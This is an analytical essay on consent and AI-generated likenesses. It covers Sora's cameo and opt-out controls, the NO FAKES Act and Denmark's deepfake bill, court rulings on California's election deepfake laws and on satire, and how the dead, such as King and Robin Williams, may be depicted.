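People who agree to the use of their likeness haven't agreed to every scene. Someone might share their Sora character with colleagues for an office birthday video and later find a draft that shows them confessing to fraud. They could delete the draft, but somebody might already have saved a copy.

The safest solution is for the person to approve each scene before the system makes it. That would work for a small group of friends, but a popular performer could receive thousands of requests a day. Sora compromised by letting people rule out broad types of scene beforehand and review the results afterwards. Its optional setting against embarrassing situations still relied on software to predict what would embarrass a particular person, the kind of judgement a consent rule is supposed to avoid.

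A disclaimer can be a condition of consent. The mayor might agree to a comedy sketch only if every copy says that the mayor never spoke the words. Someone who removes that label has gone beyond what the mayor agreed to.

### Taking consent back

The owner of a Sora character could revoke access to it, which stopped other users from putting it into new videos. The owner could also delete existing videos within Sora, but not copies on other platforms or on people's phones. OpenAI had search tools that could trace a video back to Sora, but they couldn't remove a copy from somebody else's website. When the app closed, people presumably lost the screen where they reviewed videos of themselves, while copies posted elsewhere could continue to circulate.

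A right to withdraw consent from finished work would create problems for people who had relied on that consent. An actor could license a replica for a film, take the payment and then block the film on the day of its release. It seems fairer to let people stop new depictions at any time, but withdraw finished ones only if the agreement allowed it or the maker broke its terms. A private person who agreed to appear in a joke video without payment has a better case for withdrawing consent, because nobody loses much if the video is taken down.

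### Children, bystanders and family photographs

A young child can't give meaningful consent, and a parent may agree to something the child later regrets. OpenAI used stricter moderation for pictures of children and young-looking people, and Meta limited its feature to adults' accounts. But adults often post pictures of their children, so limiting whose accounts users can tag doesn't determine whose faces the system may use.

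Getting consent from bystanders is difficult because there can be so many of them. Sora's attestation covered everyone in an uploaded photograph, but few people would contact all 40 guests in a wedding picture before animating the first dance. A company could require consent only from the people the video focuses on. That seems reasonable if the other guests stay in the background as they were in the photograph, but not if the video shows one of them slapping the groom.

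A rule that requires consent from everyone depicted would forbid some harmless family videos. Suppose someone wants to animate a picture of their grandmother holding a baby. The baby can't consent, and neither can the grandmother if she has severe dementia, so the rule forbids a video that the whole family might love. A looser rule lets one relative decide for the others, but this works badly when relatives are divorcing and both sides have the same photographs.

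In these cases, the company also has to consider the content. It could accept a relative's word for an ordinary family scene and refuse anything sexual or degrading, whatever the user says about consent. OpenAI took a version of this approach when it combined an attestation with tighter limits.

### The NO FAKES Act

The *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give everyone a legal right to decide whether others may publish realistic depictions of them. Senators Chris Coons and Marsha Blackburn and their colleagues introduced the bill, S. 4591, in May 2026, and the Senate Judiciary Committee reported an amended version on 24 June. The amended version covers any "digital replica", meaning a new, computer-generated and highly realistic representation that people can readily identify as an individual's voice or visual likeness. A representation qualifies only if the person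 did not give the performance it shows, or if they did but someone materially changed the performance's fundamental character.

The right is a property right that belongs to every individual, famous or not. People can license it, but they can't transfer it outright while they are alive. A licence granted by a living adult can last up to ten years. It must be written and signed, and include a "reasonably specific description" of the intended uses. Failing to opt out of a feature like Muse Image would not meet these requirements.

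If the person is under 18, a court must approve the licence, which can last up to five years and ends when they turn 18. Collective agreements on digital replicas are exempt from the limits for both adults and children. After a person dies, the right passes to whoever inherits it.

Replicas made under a licence can stay in use after it ends if the use follows the original terms. The clause makes no exception for children. A child actor who turns 18 could therefore prevent new replicas but might be unable to stop the use of existing ones.

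The bill restricts publication, so someone who makes a replica and keeps it on their own computer isn't liable, though under the DEFIANCE Act they could be if the image is sexual. Someone who publishes a replica is liable only if they know that the person shown didn't authorise it, or deliberately avoid finding out. Online services that host users' posts generally become liable only after they receive a valid complaint or a court order.

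Companies that offer AI tools are liable only if the tool meets at least one of three conditions:

- its primary purpose is to make unauthorised replicas of specifically identified people
- it has little commercial use apart from making them
- the company markets it for that purpose, or knowingly works with someone who does.

An app that advertises unauthorised songs in a named singer's voice would probably meet the third condition. A general image generator would probably meet none, and under the bill its developer would then not be liable for replicas that users publish. The bill would therefore not require ChatGPT to refuse the bribery video, even without a label, and the person who posted the video would face the lawsuit.

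Muse Image would have been a harder case because its feature picked out particular people by their accounts. Meta could have replied that the product as a whole had many other uses.

The bill also excludes relevant uses in genuine news coverage, documentaries and biographical works, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. It excludes "fleeting or negligible" uses too, which would probably protect someone who posts the wedding video with guests in the background. None of these exclusions applies to sexually explicit replicas. Non-profit libraries, archives and educational institutions have separate exclusions, which Manatt's *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* lists among the additions in the 2026 version.

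### The clause on disclaimers

The committee's text keeps the provision from earlier drafts that a disclaimer is no defence. Under subsection (e)(4), which was (e)(3) in the May version, defendants can't escape liability by showing they told the public that the replica was unauthorised or AI-made.

That new paragraph protects people who publish a replica that resembles a real person purely by coincidence, as long as the person isn't publicly known or their likeness has no commercial value. Under (e)(3)(B), a disclaimer that any resemblance to real people is coincidental doesn't count as evidence that it was.

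The rule makes sense if the wrong is using someone's likeness without permission, because a label doesn't change whether they agreed. The rule would cover any unauthorised replica, while the label clause in the DEFIANCE Act applies only to sexual images.

A disclaimer could still matter indirectly. The exclusion for documentary and biographical works doesn't apply if the replica gives the false impression that the recording is authentic and the person took part. A filmmaker who recreates a politician's lost speech could avoid that impression with a clear on-screen notice. The notice would help show that the film qualifies for the exclusion, but it couldn't excuse a use that no exclusion covers. Someone who posted the labelled video of the mayor taking a bribe would still have to show that it was genuine satire or commentary.

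### Free speech and signed-away faces

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online, joined the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups in a letter opposing the bill. The groups argue that it gives people a "heckler's veto" over lawful speech, because platforms will find it safer to remove a disputed video than to decide whether it is satire.

The dispute procedure supports this objection. A person can complain with an electronic signature, and the platform must remove the video as soon as feasible to keep its legal protection. Platforms that mainly host users' posts must also remove matching copies uploaded later. But the person who posted the video needs a notarized signature to challenge its removal. Even then, the platform can choose whether to restore the video, and if it does, it must wait at least 14 days, by which time a joke about the week's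 news may be out of date.

The sponsors included a penalty for people who file false complaints or who don't consider in good faith whether an exclusion covers the video. The penalty is $25,000 or the actual losses and legal costs, whichever is greater. In *Tell Congress*, a post for EFF, Trendacosta (2026) argues that these measures are too weak to stop a malicious complainant. The penalty is large enough to worry most individuals, but probably not a film studio or a wealthy politician.

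EFF also warns that a platform that wrongly decides a video is satire could owe up to $750,000 per work, though that maximum applies only to platforms that haven't made a good-faith effort to follow the bill's procedures. Those that have would owe $25,000 per work, or actual damages and profits if these are higher. But EFF is right that the bill doesn't protect a platform's honest judgement about satire. A platform that reasonably believes a video isn't a digital replica owes only actual damages, but the bill has no similar protection for one that reasonably believes a replica is satire.

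Another objection is that people could lose control of their own likeness. EFF gives the examples of a background actor who signs a release on set and an ordinary user who accepts a platform's terms of service. Trendacosta argues that the bill should have created a privacy right rather than a property right, which people can sign away.

Blackburn and Coons's bill limits such deals, as Complete Music Update (2026) points out, although EFF considers the limits insufficient. Requiring a description of intended uses should make it harder for a company to rely on a vague clause in its terms of service. The limits help the background actor less, because someone who needs the job may sign even a specific ten-year licence, and their signature doesn't show that they had much choice.

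EFF staff had also objected to a 2025 version because it let people obtain a user's identity by subpoena from a court clerk, without going to a judge. In *The NO FAKES Act Has Changed*, Trendacosta and McSherry (2025) warned that people could use these subpoenas to silence anonymous critics. The 2026 bill still allows them, although the person requesting one must swear to use the information only to protect their rights under the law.

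Blackburn says the bill targets scammers and online predators and does not threaten free speech. The sponsors' best evidence for this is the bill's list of exclusions, but the satire exclusion protects only "bona fide" work consistent with the public interest. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that these conditions have no basis in the First Amendment.

The Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), though three Republicans raised concerns about free speech. On 30 September, Blackburn tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Ted Cruz, who had voted for the bill in committee, objected that it wasn't ready and might restrict satire, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's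 signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). Coons replied that the bill had already been through hearings and committee votes, and called it the most "ready-to-go" AI bill in Congress. His reply answers the complaint that the bill wasn't ready, but not the one about satire. Cruz's objection did not defeat the bill, but the Senate will probably need an ordinary vote to pass it.

### Denmark's bill

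Denmark's well-known proposal has repeatedly missed its planned start date. An early version was due to take effect on 31 March 2026, according to *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025), and a later draft on 1 July. The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a new bill on 8 October and hopes it will take effect at the new year, according to *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (B.T., 2026). Someone had turned a picture of Stampe into a video without her consent.

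The new bill would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of other people without their consent and require technology companies to remove illegal ones quickly. Stampe also wants to leave room for satire, according to Politiken's *Kulturminister vil forbyde deling af deepfakes* (2026).

The earlier draft would have amended Danish copyright law to protect everyone, including foreigners, from realistic digital imitations of their personal characteristics, such as their face or voice. Performers would also have had a separate right against imitations of their performances. Protection would have lasted 50 years after a person's death, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2026). Because unauthorised imitations would have been illegal, people could have reported them to platforms through the EU's existing procedures.

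Like the NO FAKES Act, the draft applied to making an imitation available to the public, so an AI system could still have made one for a user to keep. It did not cover imitations that were mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche or criticism of society or people in power. But this exception did not protect misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). A clear label might therefore have helped a satirist by making a joke less likely to count as misinformation, but it could not have replaced consent for an imitation outside the exception.

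Legal scholars have also questioned whether copyright is the right tool. *Copyright or personality rights?* (Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro, 2026) compares it with personality rights, which protect people's identity and dignity. The choice matters for the same reason EFF objects to a property right. Copyright law developed mainly to let people control and sell creative work, and a face isn't something its owner created. World IP Review's *Denmark targets AI deepfakes with landmark personality rights bill* (2026) describes the October proposal in terms of personality rights. Cyprus added a right against deepfakes to its copyright law in March 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

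The harmless picture of the mayor opening a library would be a problem under both the NO FAKES Act and the earlier Danish draft, because it is realistic, the mayor never agreed to it, and it isn't satire or criticism. If a resident posted it on a community page, even with a clear AI label, the mayor could probably demand its removal unless the resident could show that it was part of a news report or fell under another exception.

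## Do public figures and satire need an exception?

The main argument for an exception is that a consent rule would let public figures block critical depictions as well as harmless ones. A mayor could approve a realistic video of themselves rescuing a dog and refuse one that mocks their broken promise to repair the roads. People who hold power over others shouldn't get to decide who may ridicule them, and few politicians would give permission.

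Defenders of the consent rule can reply that it covers only realistic depictions. A resident with a grievance could still write an article, draw a cartoon or hire an impersonator, so an exception is worth having only if realism adds something to satire, which it often does. A joke about the way a politician talks is usually funnier in the politician's own voice, and someone who has no budget and can't do impressions can now make one. But when an actor plays the president in a comedy sketch, the audience can see that the actor isn't the president, whereas a deepfake may rely on a disclaimer that someone can crop out.

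### The parody nobody believed

The leading American case on mocking public figures is *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in 1988. Hustler, a pornographic magazine, had printed a fake advertisement for the drink Campari. In it, Jerry Falwell, a famous television preacher, recalled his "first time" as a drunken encounter with his mother in an outhouse. The magazine labeled the ad a parody, not to be taken seriously, in small print at the bottom of the page.

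The jury rejected Falwell's libel claim, because nobody could reasonably have thought the advertisement described real events, but awarded him $200,000 for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public figures can't recover damages for the distress such a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact published with "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. The justices also refused to let juries punish speech for being outrageous, since jurors would be applying their own tastes.

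The decision protects very cruel jokes, but only if readers don't take them as fact. A realistic deepfake looks like a record of something that happened, so it can amount to a false statement even if nobody in it makes a false claim. Its maker also knows that the event never took place, which would usually make actual malice easy to prove. A politician's case would then depend mostly on whether a reasonable viewer would believe the video. A disclaimer can help here in a way that it can't with sexual deepfakes, because a video that viewers understand as a joke isn't a false statement of fact.

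The First Amendment limits governments and courts, not private companies, so OpenAI could refuse every request for political satire without violating it. But a company that wants to allow criticism of powerful people has to make much the same distinction as the justices did, and its system has to apply that distinction before anyone has seen the video.

### Kamala Harris's voice

On 26 July 2024, Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY" on X and YouTube. Over pictures from a Harris campaign advertisement, an AI imitation of her voice described her as "the ultimate diversity hire" who had spent four years learning from "the ultimate deep state puppet". Elon Musk shared the video the same day in a post that did not include the word "parody". His post drew more than 100 million views, according to the U.S. District Court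 for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024).

Two days later, California governor Gavin Newsom wrote that manipulating a voice in an advertisement like this one should be illegal. On 17 September, he signed two laws on deceptive election content, and Kohls sued the same day.

| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anyone who knowingly distributed the content with malice | Platforms with at least a million users in California |
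| Content covered | Realistic fakes likely to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, or to falsely undermine confidence in an election | Much the same |
| Main duty | Don't distribute it from 120 days before an election | Remove reported fakes within 72 hours during a similar period, and label others |
| Who could sue | The government and anyone who received the content | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
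| Treatment of satire | Allowed with a label | Exempt, but the law didn't define satire |
| Result in the district court | Unconstitutional | Overridden by federal law |

Under AB 2839, a satirical video had to carry a notice that it had been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody. The notice had to stay on screen for the whole video, in letters at least as large as the largest other text. At that size, it would have filled the entire frame of Kohls's video.

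The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer, later joined the case. Rickert had wanted to repost the Harris video and share AI-made images of Donald Trump running from the police, but did not because of AB 2655. This effect of such laws is hard to measure because nobody sees the jokes that people decide not to post.

### Why AB 2839 failed

In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Judge John Mendez suspended most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and ruled against all of it on 29 August 2025. Mendez (2025) accepted that California has a compelling interest in protecting its elections. One of the state's examples was robocalls before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, in which a voice that sounded like Joe Biden's told people not to vote. But a law that restricts political speech because of its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and the judge found that AB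 2839 did not.

The law punished only fakes that were likely to hurt a candidate or weaken confidence in an election. A realistic video of Harris saving a drowning child would have been legal, even if it fooled many voters. The judge called this viewpoint discrimination. A consent rule with no exception for criticism would produce a similar imbalance, because public figures could allow flattering depictions and refuse critical ones.

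AB 2839 also went much further than defamation law. It required only that harm was reasonably likely, and anyone who received a fake could sue, even if it hadn't injured them. A politician's supporters could have used it to file many lawsuits against a comedian. Mendez suggested several narrower laws, including one limited to provable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, and another that would let only the candidates who were harmed sue.

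The ruling's other suggestions are less convincing. Mendez pointed to lawsuits for defamation and invasion of privacy, but a candidate smeared in the last week of a campaign won't get a verdict before people vote. He also favoured answering false speech with fact-checks and the notes that X users add to misleading posts. California's expert argued that political deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter. That worry has some support from experiments in which fact-checks only sometimes repaired the damage to politicians' reputations. California lost this argument partly because it had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and it hadn't shown that it had tried them.

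The final problem was vagueness. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's supporters and anger everyone else, so nobody can say in advance whether it would harm the candidate's chances. Even California struggled to apply the law. It had argued in 2024 that a voter could have taken the Harris video for real, but when Mendez later asked whether the law covered the video, the state's lawyer took no position. An AI company that writes "no deceptive political content" into its policy and relies on a filter to apply it has the same problem.

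### The appeal, and a similar law in Hawaii

AB 2655 failed because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, and not because of how it treated satire. On 20 August 2025, Mendez (2025) barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video platform Rumble, and did not rule on their free-speech claims. California then agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against other online services either.

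California appealed on 19 September 2025. It filed its opening brief on 12 January 2026, and its opponents answered on 11 March, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*, a case history by Kohls's lawyers. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that California's attorney general is trying to revive AB 2655. The plaintiffs want the appeals court to uphold the ruling on Section 230, but they also argue that the law violates the First Amendment, which would matter for satire as well as for platforms. The order against AB 2839 applies only to enforcement against Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert.

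In another lawsuit by the Babylon Bee, federal judge Shanlyn Park struck down Hawaii's Act 191 on 30 January 2026 (*Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The act prohibited people from recklessly distributing deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, welcomes the decision as a victory for satire over an overly broad law.

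Two district court rulings don't settle the law for the whole country. Shapanka notes in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that the United States has no federal rules on AI in elections and no consensus among state laws. For now, companies that make image and video generators have to write their own rules for political satire.

### How big can a label be before it ruins the joke?

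Mendez's statement that a mandatory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke" is too strong as a claim about labels in general. Kohls put "PARODY" in capital letters in his title, and the video still found an enormous audience. A label does more damage when it covers the picture, interrupts the timing or gives away a twist. Satirists who choose their own wording can avoid most of this, but a notice that fills the screen ruins the joke.

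In an earlier order in 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested that a sufficiently narrow labelling rule might be constitutional. It left one part of AB 2839 in force, which required a spoken notice at the beginning and end of an audio recording, and at least every two minutes in between. The court considered this requirement reasonable on its face, but the final ruling struck it down too, because it applied only to candidates who had made fakes of themselves. The state couldn't explain why candidates and comedians needed labels more than people who set out to deceive.

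Kohls's followers knew what kind of videos he made, and everyone else who saw his post could tell from the title. Musk's followers had neither clue unless they already knew of Kohls or opened the original post. A notice inside the frame would have travelled with the video, but people scrolling on a phone can easily overlook one small enough to leave the picture intact.

Satirists could put the disclaimer at the end, where it wouldn't spoil the joke, but many viewers will have stopped watching by then. A hidden watermark wouldn't affect the joke either, but viewers can't see it. The EU's lighter disclosure duty for evident satire permits a discreet label, which viewers may still miss.

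Neither side in the California case seems to have tested how much a label spoils a joke. Researchers could show people the same parody with labels of different sizes, then ask how funny it was and whether the events in it had happened. They might find a size that keeps the parody funny without leaving viewers to think it is real. If no such size exists, a company has to rely on something in the video itself to show viewers that it is a joke.

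### When parties and governments make the fakes

Kohls was a private citizen mocking a presidential candidate. Political parties and officials also make realistic fakes, and the argument for protecting the weak against the powerful does little to justify theirs.

During the US government shutdown in October 2025, the National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), which works to elect Republican senators, posted a deepfake of Chuck Schumer, the leading Democrat in the Senate. The fake Schumer repeated "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to Punchbowl News, a political news site, while discussing his party's strategy, but the footage was fake. A small notice in the corner identified the video as AI-generated. Critics accused the NRSC of deceiving voters. Its communications director replied that opponents could "adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose".

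Although the label was accurate, viewers who missed it would think they had seen Schumer gloating on camera, and those who noticed it might conclude that he had never said the words. A better notice would have explained that the footage was fake but the quotation was real. Unlike Kohls, the NRSC couldn't object that a large notice would ruin the joke, because its advertisement was a straightforward attack.

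The White House went further in January 2026. After federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had taken part in a protest at a Minnesota church, the homeland security secretary posted a photograph of Levy Armstrong looking calm. The White House then posted an altered version without a label. It was apparently made with AI and showed her sobbing. When people complained, a White House spokesman replied that "the memes will continue".

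The altered photograph wasn't obviously a joke, since people often cry when they are arrested, and it came from an official account that many people would expect to publish authentic pictures. An exception for satire ought to protect Levy Armstrong's right to mock the White House, but the case for protecting the government when it invents evidence of a citizen's distress seems much weaker.

### Realistic or stylised?

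AI systems could permit any political mockery that doesn't look or sound like an authentic recording. They wouldn't have to judge whether something is a joke, and people can still recognize a cartoon after somebody removes its caption and reposts it.

The rule handles the Schumer video well. The NRSC could have made the same point by printing the quotation, showing a caricature of Schumer reading it or using an actor, without giving the false impression that a camera had recorded him. The rule also works for Levy Armstrong's photograph, where all the harm came from the realism.

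A rule against realistic depictions would wrongly block the Harris video. The cloned voice was realistic enough to fall under the rule, but much of the humour came from hearing a candidate seem to confess, in her own voice, to being incompetent and a puppet. A cartoon voice would have been safer but probably less funny. The rule would also stop a satirist from realistically depicting a president dancing on the moon, even though very few people would mistake that for news.

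Videos that mix obvious satire with believable fakery are also hard to classify. In September 2025, Trump posted a video in which Schumer seemed to insult his own voters while Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, stood beside him wearing a crudely added sombrero and moustache. Jeffries condemned it as bigoted, and Vice President JD Vance called it funny. The sombrero was plainly fake, but someone who only heard the speech might have thought it was real. A system that judged the picture without the sound would have classified the video as an obvious cartoon.

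### Plausible or absurd?

Another approach allows realism if the events are too ridiculous to believe. This is closer to the reasoning in *Falwell*, where the jury found that nobody could have believed the parody was fact. It would let a satirist show the mayor accepting a wheelbarrow of banknotes outside the town hall, but not an envelope of cash in a car park. It also handles the Harris video better than a ban on realism does, because candidates don't normally call themselves frauds in their own advertisements.

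However, viewers disagree about what is too ridiculous to believe. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken videos by Kohls and the Babylon Bee for authentic ones. Professional fact-checkers can be uncertain too. The website Snopes at first rated a Babylon Bee article about the late Supreme Court justice, headlined "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg", as a false claim instead of satire. People who dislike a politician may find almost any bad behaviour plausible, and foreign viewers may not know enough to recognise an exaggeration.

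An absurd fake can also do harm. The test might allow the deepfake of Nancy Pelosi siding with the Capitol rioters, which damaged her reputation even though few viewers believed it. Under *Falwell*, politicians have to tolerate some such damage from parody. But the Pelosi video wasn't a joke or a comment about anything she had done, so there was little reason to ask her to tolerate it.

The test can also exclude good satire. Suppose a resident makes a video in which the mayor, with a straight face, renames the town's potholes "traffic-calming features". The joke works because the mayor might almost say it. Making it more absurd to satisfy a filter would make it a worse joke about this mayor. A label is more useful here than for the wheelbarrow video, because a stranger couldn't tell from the scene alone that it is satire.

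### Office-holders, private people and people in the news

A company could instead base its decision on who is in the picture. American libel law already depends on who is suing. Public officials and public figures must prove actual malice, while private people can often win with weaker proof. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court reasoned that public people usually have better access to the media, so they can answer a lie, and that they have generally accepted the scrutiny that comes with their position.

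Some people are so famous that they count as public figures for every purpose, while others count only in connection with a particular controversy they chose to join. Appearing in the news isn't enough. In *Time, Inc. v. Firestone* (1976), the Court held that a wealthy woman whose divorce drew extensive press coverage was not a public figure, because a divorce isn't the kind of public controversy the rule covers.

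This approach treats the mayor differently from the colleague in the dancing video or a bystander whose worst moment goes viral. The colleague and the bystander have no public power to hold to account, and most people like them can't call a press conference to respond. The reasoning in *Firestone* also suggests limits for celebrities. Mia Goth is famous, but the fake picture of her in a T-shirt about her ex didn't criticise any use of public power, so the argument for political satire doesn't cover it.

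The photograph of Levy Armstrong shows how the test can fail. She had voluntarily joined a public controversy, so a court might well treat her as a public figure in connection with it. A system that allowed realistic fakes of public figures could then have helped the government humiliate someone it had just arrested. The test depends only on the status of the person depicted, while the argument about power also depends on who makes the fake. A generator usually lacks that information, and officials can have a junior employee type the request from a personal account.

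It therefore makes more sense to base the exception on public office than on fame, and to limit it to depictions of how people seek or use that office. The pothole video would qualify, since repairing roads is part of the mayor's job. A fake of the mayor weeping at a parent's funeral would not. Neither would a sexual deepfake, which gives voters no information about how the mayor governs. The parody of Falwell was sexual too, but it was text that nobody believed, with no sexual image of him.

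Even this narrower test is hard to apply, because the system has to identify who holds office. Rumble counted at least 866 candidates in California's 2026 elections, not including write-ins, and Mendez concluded that platforms couldn't be expected to know what each of them had or hadn't said. A generator will recognise the governor, but probably not a candidate for a school board. If it treats unfamiliar faces as private people, residents can satirise national politicians but not the local ones who decide whether their school stays open. If it accepts the user's word that somebody is a councillor, a teenager can get a realistic image of a classmate by claiming the classmate is one.

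## Who may decide how the dead are depicted?

Teachers, historians and critics have good reasons to depict Martin Luther King Jr., but an exception limited to office-holders would not cover him because he never held public office. He also can't give or refuse consent. OpenAI's Sora app required permission from living people but let users depict "historical figures", so the dead had less protection than the living.

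### King and Williams on Sora

Within three weeks of Sora's launch in September 2025, users had made realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a grocery store, speeding away from the police and acting out racial stereotypes, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'*. Other clips showed Michael Jackson doing stand-up comedy and Stephen Hawking performing tricks in his wheelchair. Sora put a visible watermark on downloaded videos, so anyone who recognised the mark knew the clip was AI-made.

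The watermark did not address the families' objections, because none of the families complained of being fooled. Robin Williams's daughter Zelda asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father, who died in 2014, and Martin Luther King Jr.'s daughter Bernice joined her. George Carlin's daughter was getting daily emails about AI videos of him, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Zelda Williams objected that strangers were using her father as a puppet to collect likes, and that he would not have wanted it.

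OpenAI replied that there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures, but that representatives of public figures who were "recently deceased" could ask it to stop. It did not tell Axios what "recently" meant. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Tightens Sora Rules on Dead-Celeb Clips* reports that Sora was already blocking videos of Michael Jackson, who had been dead for 16 years. On 16 October, OpenAI paused depictions of King, who had been dead for 57 years. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*, quotes the company's joint statement with King's estate, which left out the word "recently". OpenAI does not seem to have defined "recently deceased" publicly before it closed the app in April 2026, and it probably decided case by case.

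This approach favours estates with good lawyers. The A.V. Club's *You can't make "disrespectful" videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora* reports that there was no formal way to opt out, and that an executive at a Hollywood agency called attempts to do so "slow and cumbersome". Rosenberg objects in *Forgiveness Before Permission* that OpenAI left estates to search the internet for misuse themselves. Someone who died without heirs had nobody to make the request. One company's decision also doesn't bind the makers of other tools. Tech Times UK's *Robin Williams' Daughter Slams Late Actor's AI Video* (2026) reports that Zelda Williams condemned another AI video of her father in September 2026, five months after the app closed.

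Bernice King rejected the free-speech argument, writing that many of the videos "never rose to the level of free speech". This is doubtful as a claim about American law after the *Falwell* ruling on parody, but it is a better reply to a private company. Viewers learn nothing about Martin Luther King Jr. from a video of him shoplifting, so blocking it does very little harm to history or criticism.

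### Whose interests are at stake?

Suppose a mayor dies, and a resident posts a realistic video, with a disclaimer, of the mayor taking a bribe. The mayor wanted to be remembered as honest. The mayor's children may find the video painful, and the estate may own commercial rights to the mayor's face. The town also has an interest in an accurate record of who governed it. The passage of time and the use of a disclaimer affect each of these interests differently.

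| Interest | Effect of time | What a label can do |
|---|---|---|
| The dead person's own wishes and reputation | None, if these interests survive death at all | Reduce false beliefs, but not make an unwanted depiction wanted |
| Relatives' feelings | They usually ease, and the relatives eventually die too | Little |
| The estate's property | It lasts as long as the law allows | Make a false endorsement less likely, but not replace a licence |
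| Accurate history | It matters more as witnesses die | A lot, if it explains what somebody invented |

OpenAI's use of the word "recently" makes most sense as a way to protect relatives, because if dead people have interests of their own, those interests have no obvious reason to expire after ten years, or seventy.

Relatives and estates can also want different things. In 2014 King's estate, which his sons controlled, sued his daughter Bernice for his Bible and Nobel Peace Prize medal, which it wanted to sell. A company that promises control to "families" may have to choose between relatives who disagree.

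The risk to history depends partly on when the person lived. King was filmed many times, so viewers could mistake a fake clip for real footage they hadn't seen before. Nobody will mistake a video of Julius Caesar for a real recording, however lifelike it is, though it may still give viewers false ideas about ancient Rome, as feature films already do.

### Can anyone harm the dead?

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death can't be bad for us, because once it comes we no longer exist. His argument applies even more directly to what happens after we die. If Robin Williams no longer exists, it is hard to say whom a video of him could harm, apart from his family.

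George Pitcher answered this argument in *The Misfortunes of the Dead* (1984) by distinguishing the corpse from the person who was once alive. He argued that a later event can harm that person, though not the corpse, by defeating something the person wanted. This seems to require a video made in 2025 to affect the past, but Pitcher replied that the later event needn't cause anything in the past. If the world were destroyed during the term of Ronald Reagan's successor, for example, it would have been true throughout Reagan's presidency that he was the second-to-last president, though nobody could have known it. Similarly, a video can make it true during Williams's life that people would one day use his likeness against his wishes.

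Joel Feinberg defended a similar view in *Harm to Others*, published the same year, starting from harms to the living. If people in a distant town spread a vicious lie about you, they damage your good name even if you never hear of it and suffer no consequences. On this view, harm doesn't require a bad experience, so other people can still damage some of a person's interests after death.

Critics can reply that a living person might still lose a job over the lie or hear about it, while a dead person can do neither. Joan Callahan argued in *On Harming the Dead* (1987) that our apparent duties to the dead come from concern for their heirs or from values we hold ourselves. Ernest Partridge, in *Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect* (1981), also denied that the dead have interests, but thought that the living benefit from a practice of respecting them. Most of us want some assurance that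 others will honour our wills and treat our reputations fairly after we die.

For Pitcher and Feinberg, a label's value depends on what the person wanted. A label could protect much of the mayor's interest in an honest reputation, though warnings about fakes of living people only partly repair the damage. It wouldn't help someone who didn't want to be simulated at all. For Callahan, the dead mayor has no complaint, so the label matters only for its effects on the living. It may inform the town but leave the children just as upset. On Partridge's argument, a label has some value because people can expect it to limit lies about them after they die, but it offers little reassurance to a living actor who dreads having a digital copy made to perform after their death.

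The two sides disagree most sharply when no relatives are left. For example, a woman who hated being photographed might have sat for one portrait and died without family in 1900. If a history channel now animates the portrait and labels it clearly, she may have a complaint on Feinberg's view, though the educational value could outweigh it. On Callahan's view, nobody has a complaint unless the animation misleads or offends someone alive. Feinberg's view needs a limit, or every passing preference of the dead would bind the living for ever. A settled wish that shaped much of someone's life seems to deserve more weight than an occasional dislike of cameras.

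### Christopher Pelkey's statement in court

Christopher Pelkey's family wanted an AI recreation of him to appear in an Arizona courtroom. Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Pelkey in a road-rage confrontation in 2021, and a jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing on 1 May 2025, after ten people had spoken in support of Pelkey, his sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI version of him addressed the court, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025).

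The video began with a spoken disclaimer that this was a version of Pelkey recreated through AI. Speaking words that Wales had written, the recreated Pelkey told Horcasitas that he believed in forgiveness and that in another life the two men could have been friends.

Judge Todd Lang said he loved the video and felt it was genuine, and that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" reflected what others had said about his character. He then sentenced Horcasitas to 10½ years, the maximum and more than prosecutors had requested.

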